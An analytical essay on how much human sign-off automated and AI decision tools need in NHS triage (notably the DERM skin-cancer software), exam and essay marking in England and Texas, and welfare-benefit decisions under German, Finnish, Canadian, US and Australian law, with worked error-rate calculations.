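Triage means deciding which patients a clinician will see, which clinician will see them, and how soon. These decisions can affect a patient's health even though nobody is treated at this stage. Suppose a GP refers a man with a changing mole. On England's urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, he should learn within 28 days whether he has cancer. On the routine list he might wait up to a year, according to a software company's evidence in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). If the mole is a melanoma, the choice of list may determine whether it spreads before anyone treats it.

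### Call handlers at NHS 111

England already lets people who aren't clinicians triage patients. When someone phones NHS 111, the health service's line for urgent problems, a call handler works through questions on a screen. The answers lead to an outcome such as an ambulance, a GP appointment or self-care advice. Clinicians have approved the algorithm in advance, and their approval is a form of rule-level sign-off, much like a patient group direction.

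The NHS 111 precedent supports AI triage only in part. Clinicians can check the call handlers' questions line by line before approving them, which they can't do with software that judges a photograph. A call handler can also hear that a caller is gasping or confused and pass the call to a clinician. NHS 111 is therefore a precedent for triage that doesn't involve a clinician in every case, but not for triage without any human contact.

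### The patient whom no clinician sees

| Use of AI | What the software decides | What happens to a patient whom no clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist | The patient gets no referral and waits for the next screening |
| Skin-lesion triage with DERM | Whether a dermatologist needs to review the lesion | The patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice to watch the lesion |
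| Breast screening in the MASAI trial | Whether one or two radiologists read the scan | There is no such patient, because a radiologist reads every scan |

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in their sight. Autonomous screening software examines photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient, and no eye specialist checks the result first. The developer of one such system has accepted liability for its results. That is fair to the clinic staff who take the photographs, since they usually can't read them well enough to catch a mistake. People with diabetes also return for regular screening, so the software may catch a missed case the next year.

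The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious use of AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

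The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The trial showed, as intended, that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. AusDoc's headline overstates this result, since a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% fall in invasive interval cancers, which could also easily be due to chance because it is based on even fewer cases.

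Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that it produced no more false positives.

The MASAI trial is good evidence for dropping the second radiologist from most scans, but it didn't test dropping the first. A British trial of nearly 700,000 women won't test that either, because a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

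### NICE's decision on DERM

DERM, software made by the London company Skin Analytics, can replace the only specialist who would have assessed a patient after a GP's referral. Staff photograph the skin lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the software suggests a diagnosis. An NHS dermatologist reviews the case if DERM labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without any clinician looking at the photograph.

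NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM. A resolution panel later found that NICE's committee had not followed the institute's framework for early assessments. The panel concluded that, given the committee's own findings about benefits and risks, NICE should have allowed the NHS to use DERM while researchers gathered more evidence. NICE allowed this for three years in May 2025.

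Under NICE's conditions, a healthcare professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin, because the studies included very few of them. The NHS must also monitor DERM's performance, and the company must gather the missing evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that sites should consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician checks DERM's result, and may move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence in implementation practices". The document sets no number of cases or pass mark for that move, unlike Utah's rules for prescription renewals.

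NHS England also recommends obtaining patients' informed consent, and British rules on automated decisions that use health data may require explicit consent. In a study of 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, described in HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), 86% consented to an autonomous decision. A trust needs enough dermatologists to assess patients who do not consent.

NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. But according to the update notes in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE no longer requires a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess photographs remotely, for its next decision. It rates the existing evidence on this point as good but indirect. NICE should have kept the requirement, because a direct comparison would show whether patients lose anything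 when software replaces the dermatologist.

Meanwhile, all 18 NHS trusts in South East England are due to start using DERM from autumn 2026, in a three-year programme covering 9 million people (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Skin Analytics (2026) expects that the trusts could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment. Northern Ireland has also approved autonomous use.

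### Eighteen missed cancers

According to NICE, 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. In the company's data from NHS services, DERM detected 97% of cancers. Suppose GPs refer 10,000 suitable lesions, and DERM discharges 70% of the benign ones, which is near the top of the range in NICE's evidence.

| | Cancers | Benign lesions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred by GPs | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
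| Passed to a dermatologist | 582 | 2,820 | 3,402 |
| Discharged | 18 | 6,580 | 6,598 |

One discharged lesion in 367 is a cancer.

That rate can improve even if DERM finds no more cancers. The company's economic model assumed that DERM would discharge only 42% of benign lesions. Under that assumption, DERM would miss the same 18 cancers among 3,966 discharges, or 1 in 220. A trust should therefore track both the share of cancers that DERM misses and the share of its discharges that are wrong. Skin Analytics advertises that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. If that figure is the share of discharges that are right, 1 in 200 discharges is wrong.

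Two NHS studies of patients whom DERM would have discharged got very different results. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reported no cancers among 1,783 such patients assessed by the newer version of DERM. A rate of 1 in 367 would have produced about five.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title, doubted that the count was complete. After the company changed the algorithm, the share of cases with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at one of the two hospitals, and fell similarly at the other. A new algorithm can't halve the amount of cancer in the patients GPs refer. The critics suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy when the researchers analysed the data. *Response* conceded that the point about missing outcomes was partly correct but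 denied that it substantially undermined the study's results.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital department in north-west England. Dermatologists checked 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis and would not have sent the patient straight to clinic. They sent 80 of these patients for a face-to-face assessment, and biopsies found four cancers that DERM had classified as benign. DERM therefore missed a cancer in at least 1 in 78 of the cases checked. The rate could be higher, because the 231 patients the dermatologists discharged did not have biopsies.

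Differences between the patients probably explain part of the gap. The study's accuracy figures imply about 148 cancers among its 1,230 lesions, or 12%, twice NICE's rate. At that rate, the 10,000 referrals would include 1,200 cancers, and DERM would miss 36 among 6,196 discharges, or 1 in 172. Four cancers in 311 cases would then be somewhat unlucky but not extraordinary. So even if DERM performs in line with NICE's figures, discharged patients at one hospital may face twice the risk of a missed cancer as those at another.

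### Comparing DERM with dermatologists

Dermatologists miss cancers too, so 18 missed cancers might be better or worse than what patients get now. NICE cites two studies that compared DERM with human assessment. Applied to the same 10,000 lesions, their results would be:

| Study | Cancers missed by DERM | Cancers missed by dermatologists | Benign lesions DERM clears | Benign lesions dermatologists clear |
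|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, against teledermatology | 36 | 18 | 6,890 | 6,759 |
| DERM-003, against face-to-face review | 24 | 37 | 4,230 | 7,276 |

DERM missed more cancers than the dermatologists in one study and fewer in the other. Neither study was designed to show that the two were equivalent, and the uncertainty is large. In DERM-005, DERM's true number of misses could plausibly be between 11 and 92. NICE's committee concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, which is correct but weaker than evidence that it is as sensitive.

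For melanoma alone, the results favour DERM. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma face to face were right 98.9% of the time. Stanciuc reports 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease.

Most trusts have to decide whether to keep the second read. NICE's external assessors estimated that it could raise the share of cancers detected from 95% to about 98%, or 18 more cancers in the example. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* claims that dropping it saves a trust about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for every 10,000 referrals. On these estimates, each extra cancer found requires 50 appointments and about £3,300. If DERM alone detects 97%, the second read finds only six more cancers, and each requires 150 appointments and £10,000.

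At the hospital that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, reviewers needed only 20 face-to-face assessments to find each extra cancer. The NHS already accepts a similar yield from urgent GP referrals, about one in 17 of which leads to a cancer diagnosis. The second read therefore looks worthwhile at that hospital, although four cancers is a small number to base a policy on.

The best argument for dropping the second read is that other patients need those appointments. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on the urgent pathway did not get an answer within 28 days. But NICE was unsure that DERM would free much capacity overall, because some patients who leave the urgent pathway will join the routine list with conditions that still need treatment. The newer study of 8,391 patients is more encouraging. It estimated a 62% gain in clinical capacity, and HealthDay reports that missed cancers were rare, with no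 adverse outcomes in the follow-up available. Still, the two sites discharged only 31% and 25% of patients autonomously, far fewer than the 66% in the example.

### What catches the 18

NHS England's *Exploring the future* describes a safety net for patients whose lesions DERM labels benign. They should get detailed information on checking their skin and, six months later, a text message that reminds them to look at the lesion and explains how to come back. Six months is a reasonable interval for a basal cell carcinoma, which usually grows slowly and seldom spreads, but it is a long time to leave a melanoma untreated.

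A patient who comes back should see a dermatologist. DERM's algorithm is fixed, so it may well give a similar photograph the same label.

The trust also needs to find missed cancers in patients who don't come back. Checking a random 10% of the 6,598 discharges would cover only about two of the 18 cancers, and the reviewers might miss those as well. Matching every discharged patient against the national cancer registry after a year or two would find far more, including those diagnosed at other hospitals. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the registry as a possible data source. Registry matching should be a condition of autonomous discharge, because without it a trust could miss cancers for years without knowing.

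### Who answers for a discharge

In *BMA*, its response to principles from the British Medical Association, Skin Analytics accepts legal responsibility for DERM's decisions within the software's intended use. The company argues that autonomous discharge makes liability clearer, because nobody can blame a reviewing clinician for the software's mistake. This argument has some merit, because people often blame the nearest operator when an automated system fails. But the promise covers compensation from a company, and it may not cover harm from a blurred photograph, a lesion on the sole of the foot that DERM should never have assessed, or a reminder that the trust forgot to send.

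Someone also has to choose how cautious the software should be. According to Earnshaw and colleagues, a trust can have the algorithm adjusted to its risk preference. A setting that discharges more benign lesions will usually also miss more cancers, so whoever picks it is deciding roughly how many missed cancers the trust will accept.

One consultant dermatologist should sign for that setting across the South East. A single trust with 10,000 suitable referrals a year would have only about 18 missed cancers a year, so it could easily mistake a worsening algorithm for bad luck. Someone who sees the registry results from all 18 trusts would notice the decline sooner. That person needs the power to bring back the second read at every trust at once. Each trust should also name a clinician who is accountable for its photographs, its checks on which lesions are suitable, and its reminders.

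The regional owner should sign again before trusts use DERM in a new setting. In June, Skin Analytics (2026) announced a certified version for ordinary smartphones, meant for places such as pharmacies. Its users may not have seen a GP first, and the photographs are taken without the magnifying lens, so results from hospital clinics may not apply.

### Triage in general practice

The AI triage tool being rolled out through the NHS App asks patients about their symptoms, adapts its questions to their answers, and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* sets a target of reaching more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028. For now, clinicians review all of the tool's advice and can override it, according to UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends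 NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*.

NHS England's main published result is a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at one practice in Sussex. *Statistics, claims and AI* (Trust the Evidence, 2026) reports that the figure comes from an internal evaluation, which the newsletter could not obtain. The evaluation compared the practice's phone data from one winter with data from the winter before AI triage began. It did not include a similar practice for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the fall was due to AI triage.

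A shorter queue also isn't evidence of safe triage. The more serious danger is undertriage, giving patients a lower priority than they need. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests need same-day care. A tool that marked every request as routine would be right 99% of the time but miss all ten urgent cases. Undertriage is even more dangerous in an emergency department, where a patient can deteriorate within hours while waiting.

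Clinicians could measure undertriage by assessing a random sample of requests without seeing the tool's advice. The practice could also check how many patients sent to a pharmacy or told to look after themselves ended up in hospital within a week. Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, a campaign group for older people, warned that patients in pain or confusion might misreport their symptoms, so the sample should include many people likely to struggle with the questions. NHS England should publish these results before any practice stops reviewing the tool's advice.

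### Raising urgency, lowering it and discharging

Software can raise a patient's urgency without anyone approving the individual case, because a clinician then sees the patient sooner and can correct a mistake. False alarms still take up time that other patients need, as when DERM passes a benign lesion to a dermatologist. A named clinician should therefore approve the threshold for raising urgency and monitor how long other patients wait.

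Whether software may lower a patient's urgency depends on how long the new wait is. If it moves someone from Tuesday to Thursday, approval of the rule is enough, as long as the patient has a guaranteed latest date and a way to report getting worse. A move from the 28-day pathway to a list with a year's wait can do as much harm as a discharge, so a clinician should approve it. Earnshaw and colleagues describe three patients whose lesions DERM labelled as probable actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous skin condition. All three had cancer, and one had an invasive melanoma. The patients' hospital saw them in clinic, but a trust that treated this label as low priority might have found the melanoma much later.

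Discharge needs the strongest evidence, because nobody is due to see the patient again. Autonomous eye screening is easier to justify, since the patient returns for the next test. For skin lesions, The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* reports that the British Association of Dermatologists recommended in 2025 that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence. Later results don't yet justify dropping that advice everywhere. A trust should keep the second read until several thousand reviewed discharges show that the second read finds very few cancers, and the trust can show that the appointments saved go to patients who are waiting. NHS England only asks trusts to consider a second read at the start, so a trust in the South East could follow the guidance and still let DERM discharge patients on its own from the first day.

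## Applying the steps to exam and essay grading

Suppose a student needs a B in English to take up a university place, and the lowest total that earns a B is 60. Her exam consists of ten written answers, and a panel of senior examiners who read them carefully would give her exactly 60. She could lose the place if her total came out one mark lower.

### Four decisions behind one grade

| Decision | Who or what usually makes it | Whom a mistake affects |
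|---|---|---|
| Mark for one answer | An examiner, or a scoring engine that has learned from examiners' marks | One student, or many if an engine repeats it |
| Grade boundary | Senior examiners, who choose the lowest total for each grade | Everyone near that total |
| Final award | Software that adds up the marks and applies the boundary | Everyone, if the software adds wrongly |
| Appeal | A second examiner | The student who appealed |

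Software can award the final grade, because it only applies boundaries that people have set. A named person can sign for each boundary, since an exam has only a few. It is harder to decide whether software may also mark the essays, because there may be millions of marks and each essay needs judgement. The software's mark can decide the grade of a student close to a boundary, but rarely that of a student several marks away.

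England cancelled its exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so there were no scripts to mark or re-mark. Ofqual, the country's exam regulator, calculated A-level grades with a model that combined each school's past results with its teachers' ranking of their students. The model could produce a plausible spread of grades for a school and still be unfair to an individual student. A brilliant student could lose a grade because earlier students at the school had done badly. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments, and the government dropped the model within days.

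### Ofqual's rule against a sole AI marker

In September 2023 Ofqual told exam boards that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. The rule rests partly on the definition of an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023) quotes it as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", and who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Software is not a person, so it can't be an assessor however well it marks.

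Ofqual (2024) does not count software as AI if experts have clearly set the marking rules and the software can't go beyond them. But Ofqual could change this definition, so the reasons behind it matter more. Ofqual was worried about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how AI awards marks.

*Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, sets out the problems in more detail. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and even experts struggle to explain why. The confidence they report may not match their accuracy. Studies have found that AI marks some demographic groups less reliably than others. Exam boards could also lose marking expertise, and students could learn to tailor their writing to the AI marker.

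Some of these objections apply only to newer software. Williamson notes that an older type of engine, which scores answers on features its designers chose, always gives the same answer the same mark, and that experts can fully interpret it. It can still learn examiners' biases. Ofqual's definition of an assessor would exclude both older and newer types, so the rule excludes more software than the concern about transparency justifies. Williamson doesn't reject automated marking in principle, but thinks each qualification needs its own evidence.

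Ofqual updated its AI policy in July 2026. Its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children. Ofqual kept its five objectives, including fairness and public confidence, but now puts more emphasis on efficiency and economic growth.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January that AI makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Dyson (2026) reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that Bauckham has since acknowledged AI can cut costs and increase accuracy elsewhere in the exam system. He still considers it a poor marker. The difficulty of challenging AI is the more lasting problem, because software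 may come to make fewer mistakes than examiners and still be unable to justify a mark.

### The case that people mark inconsistently

Examiners get tired, and their standards drift as they mark. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that exam boards already know this, since they use second marking and statistical monitoring. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully moderated marks on more than 91% of answers. The system sent answers to people when its confidence was low.

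This is a good argument against comparing AI with a perfect examiner. If examiners matched the moderated marks on only 85% of the same answers, the AI would probably give fairer results on average. But the association doesn't give the examiners' match rate or name the project. It also doesn't say whether the 91% includes the answers that went to people, which were probably the hardest.

### What agreement figures measure

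An agreement rate treats a disagreement of one mark like a disagreement of five. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the size of each disagreement and allows for agreement by luck:

κ = 1 − Σ*d*²*O* / Σ*d*²*E*

Here *d* is the difference between the two marks, *O* is the number of essays that received a given pair of marks, and *E* is the number expected if the engine's marks were unrelated to the examiner's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

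Suppose an examiner and an engine each mark 100 essays out of 2:

| | Engine gives 0 | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner gives 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Examiner gives 1 | 2 | 55 | 3 | 60 |
| Examiner gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 59 | 21 | 100 |

The examiner and the engine agree on 91 of the 100 essays. They differ by one mark on each of the other nine, so the top of the fraction is 9. The bottom uses the expected counts, *E*, each of which is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. For essays with 0 from the examiner and 2 from the engine, *E* is 20 × 21 ÷ 100, or 4.2. Multiplying every *E* by its squared difference in marks and adding the results gives 81, so kappa is 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89.

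If all nine disagreements had been between 0 and 2, agreement would still be 91%, but kappa would fall to about 0.55. If 91 of the essays deserved a 1, an engine that gave every essay a 1 regardless of its content would reach 91% agreement but have a kappa of 0.

A high kappa can mislead too. An engine that mainly rewards length may match examiners' marks because good students tend to write more, until students learn to pad their essays. If the engine marked a small group too low, such as students who write in dialect, kappa would barely change. Williamson therefore considers agreement with human marks insufficient on its own.

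### How 91% agreement can change grades

Suppose an engine grades the student who deserves 60. It gives the right mark on 91% of answers, and the rest are equally likely to be one mark too high or one mark too low, independently of each other. Some errors may cancel out over her ten answers, but she still has about a one in four chance of missing the B.

| Total the student deserves | Chance of missing the B |
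|---|---|
| 60 | 26% |
| 61 | 5% |
| 62 | 0.6% |

Students who deserve 59 or less have matching chances of getting a B by mistake. If 10,000 students take the exam and 300 deserve each total near the boundary, about 190 get the wrong grade, and half of those grades are too high. With five such boundaries, about 960 students get the wrong grade, or nearly one in ten. Examiners would misgrade more students if they gave the right mark less often than the engine does.

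Errors that all go one way are more dangerous for her. If every wrong mark were a mark too low, she would miss the B 61% of the time. Senior examiners could lower the boundary if the engine were equally harsh to everyone, but lowering it wouldn't be fair if the engine were harsh only to some students.

The exam board could ask examiners to re-mark every paper the engine gave 59 or 60, and do the same at the other boundaries. That would be about 3,000 of the 10,000 papers. If the examiners made no mistakes, they would correct roughly four-fifths of the wrong grades. This is worth doing, though it uses up a good part of the time the engine was supposed to save.

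### Texas lets an engine mark most answers

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR. The engine learned from 3,000 answers that humans had scored in two rounds, according to the Texas Tribune (2024). The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers that year, down from about 6,000.

The engine scores each answer first, except on Spanish-language tests, and the Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of answers to people. These include answers with warning codes and answers on which the engine has low confidence that its score matches a human's. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools, lists the codes. An answer gets one if, for instance, it is very short, repeats itself, looks off-topic or contains ideas the engine doesn't recognise.

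The human share therefore has to cover both the answers the engine flags and a check for mistakes it made with high confidence. If the engine flags 20% of the answers to a question, a 25% share leaves only 5% for that check. In its 2024 study, the Texas Education Agency found that the engine did badly on low-confidence answers, which suggests the agency is right to send those to people. It also reported that every question met its performance criteria on a random sample, which is better evidence about the answers that nobody reads.

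Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore a STAAR test. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. A group of districts has sued over the computer grading.

Neither side can calculate an error rate from these figures. Less than 0.5% of the scores for written answers on the reading tests changed, but districts requested rescoring for only about 2% of the 3.2 million students who took them. About 21% of requests succeeded, but districts choose the tests whose scores they expect to rise. The comparison between people and the engine is also unclear. People had given 42% of the scores that later rose, although they score only about a quarter of answers. Because people also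 get the answers that are hardest to score, this doesn't clearly support the e-Assessment Association.

Texas now automatically rescores reading tests that fall within one point of the next performance level. In Northside, a San Antonio district, this affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). This is a sensible use of human markers, but it covers only students just below a level. The state also doesn't lower scores on review, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). A student who passed by mistake keeps the pass and may miss out on extra help.

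For other students, a review depends on the district, which pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't change. At this year's success rate, that comes to about $190 per corrected score. KSAT reports that another San Antonio district requested no reviews because it concluded that reviews wouldn't improve its scores or its schools' ratings. But a student may need a review even if it wouldn't help the district's ratings. At one Dallas high school in 2025, rescoring moved seven students from failing English to passing, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

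The agency says scoring every essay by hand would cost another $15–20 million a year and delay results. That is about $5 or $6 for each student who took a reading test, so Texas could probably afford to have people read many more of the answers near a boundary. The state will have to test its scoring again anyway, because three shorter tests replace STAAR from 2027–28.

### The error a teacher found in Massachusetts

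In 2025 a fault in automated scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays on Massachusetts's state tests. A teacher in Lowell discovered it that summer when she read her pupils' essays and saw that some preliminary scores didn't fit them. Her district alerted the state, and the testing contractor rescored the affected essays.

She could do this because she had both the essays and the scores. Several odd scores in the same class suggest a fault, though a single one may be a matter of opinion. Exam boards that use an engine should send schools the marked answers before results become final, and give teachers someone to call who can order a wider search.

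### Feedback, coursework and final awards

A teacher can let software comment on practice essays without approving each comment, because no grade depends on the comments and a student who gets bad advice can ask about it in the next lesson. The teacher should still read some of the comments, because the software might give the whole class the same bad advice for months.

Coursework marks count towards a qualification, and England's rules in effect require case-level sign-off for them. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the exam boards' joint council (JCQ), allows teachers to use AI to help with marking. But a person must review all the work in full, decide the mark regardless of what the AI suggests, and remain responsible for it.

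In November 2026 Will van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called this guidance absurd, according to Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026). He objected that it lets teachers use any chatbot without training, and that no evidence shows ordinary chatbots can mark. According to HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, the council answered that AI must never be the sole or primary marker.

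The council's rule is strict enough as written, but, as van Reyk points out, a teacher with 30 essays to mark and a suggested mark beside each may only skim them. Schools should have teachers record their own mark before they see the AI's, and ask a second teacher to read any essay where the two marks differ widely. The problem may matter less in future, because Ofqual plans to propose changes to A-level history and English coursework. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) explains that it is increasingly hard to tell whether students wrote the work themselves.

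For final exams, exam boards in England can use AI in the same way to find marks that an examiner should look at again, a kind of quality assurance that Ofqual supports. If an exam system elsewhere lets an engine set the marks, a named chief examiner should approve the engine separately for each question, after seeing its errors near the grade boundaries and for different groups of students. The chief examiner also needs the power to withdraw the engine and have people re-mark every answer to that question. The EU's AI Act will add further duties, since it treats software that evaluates students as high-risk.

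### Appealing against a machine's mark

If an engine gave the student 59, someone who hasn't seen the engine's marks should read her answers and decide her appeal. That person should explain each mark using the mark scheme, because the student can't contest a mark justified only by her essay's statistical resemblance to other people's.

An exam board might reasonably tell reviewers to change an examiner's mark only if no competent examiner could have given it, because essays often have more than one defensible mark and the first examiner has already used their judgement. A reviewer has no reason to defer to an engine, which has used no judgement, so the reviewer's own mark should replace the engine's.

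The board should record which version of the engine marked the paper, the engine's confidence in the mark and whether a person saw the answer. If the appeal succeeds, the chief examiner can then look for the same mistake in other papers. Texas does something similar for very short typed answers, which its scoring engine doesn't mark. In 2026 experts reviewed the rules for accepting these answers, and about 27,200 students gained credit without asking, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The state education agency's example of a rule change is accepting "ferst" for "first".

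The people who run appeals need to be independent of those who approved the engine. Ofqual fined the awarding body EAL £150,000 in 2026, partly because it had not followed its appeals policy in a way that guaranteed impartiality. There was no evidence that this changed the result of any appeal, but a student who loses before a biased panel can't easily get such evidence.

Appeals also have to be quick. In Texas, rescored results have arrived weeks after the end of the school year. A student whose mark is corrected that late may already have lost her university place, so the board should re-mark papers just below a grade boundary before it publishes any grades.

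## Applying the steps to benefits assessment

A tenant can lose their home if a wrong benefits decision is corrected too late. Suppose a kitchen worker loses most of her shifts and claims a benefit that falls as her earnings rise. She works four shifts some weeks and none in others, so no single payslip shows what she has to live on.

### Six decisions in one claim

| Step | What a fixed rule can settle | What needs judgement |
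|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Whether her name and birth date match official records | Whether a mismatch is a typing error or an impostor |
| Eligibility | Whether she is old enough and lives in the country | Whether she and her flatmate live as a couple |
| Amount | How much to pay for a given fortnight's earnings | Which fortnight a late payment from her employer belongs to |
| Fraud flag | Whether her figures differ from her employer's | Whether she meant to deceive anyone |
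| Refusal | Whether her earnings are over the limit | Whether missing papers are a good enough reason to refuse her |
| Debt recovery | The gap between what she received and what she was due | Whether to reclaim it from someone who can't pay |

The rules in the middle column give correct results only if the agency has the right facts. The formula for the benefit amount is simple arithmetic, but it will give the wrong amount if the earnings entered are wrong.

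### Laws that let software decide

Germany allows full automation only for the middle column. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets software issue a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have discretion when they may choose between lawful outcomes, such as reclaiming a debt or waiving it. They have a margin of assessment when courts largely accept their evaluation, for example of an exam performance.

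Most German benefits, however, come under the social code, which has a looser test. Section 31a of its tenth book lets an agency automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would have missed. If the kitchen worker writes that her employer paid her June wages in July, the agency must consider this even if the form has no box for it.

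Finland's law has been in force since May 2023. Hirvonen (2023) noted that the government's proposal covered only fully automated decisions that follow rules. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, sends cases that need individual assessment to an official and does not use learning AI for its automated decisions. Each agency must also adopt a deployment decision that sets out the procedure and its conditions. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes its own. Under Finland's constitution, civil servants are responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, so agencies have to settle who is responsible for the rules.

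Canada ties human involvement to the harm a decision could do. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments assign each system one of four levels. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, where the effects are usually short-term and reversible. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. Level III systems need approval from the department's most senior official, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also covers tools that only assist officers, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign the result. In June 2025 the government amended the directive to strengthen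 senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

The Canadian approach has a weakness when applied to benefits, because the department assesses the system as a whole. A grant and a refusal therefore need the same degree of human involvement, although a refusal can do far more harm to the claimant. A later payment can formally reverse a refusal, but it won't undo an eviction that the refusal caused. The directive partly makes up for this. For all but the lowest-impact systems, the department must explain in plain language any decision that denies a benefit.

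SNAP, the American food aid program, has a stricter rule. Under the Food and Nutrition Act, the staff who certify that households are eligible must be merit-system employees, meaning public employees hired for competence rather than political loyalty. In guidance from January 2024, the Department of Agriculture let states automate routine tasks but still expected these staff to decide who is eligible. A state can therefore use software to compare an applicant's wages with payroll data, but the software cannot approve even a simple claim alone. Congress has considered giving contractors more of this work, including in a 2024 House farm bill, so the statute may change.

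The SNAP rule protects applicants from a contractor that profits from refusals. But it also makes eligible people wait for an officer, even when nobody doubts the claim.

### A letter that nobody had read

Australian law often treats a computer's decision as an official's own. The Social Security (Administration) Act, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for a program to make decisions, and counts each one as the head's decision. A claimant therefore has a decision to appeal against even if no human considered the claim. Without a provision like this, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision.

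Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 a tax officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, a figure "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

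The officer had never read the letter. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. In 2016 the tax office cancelled a small part of the interest and wanted Pintarich to pay the rest.

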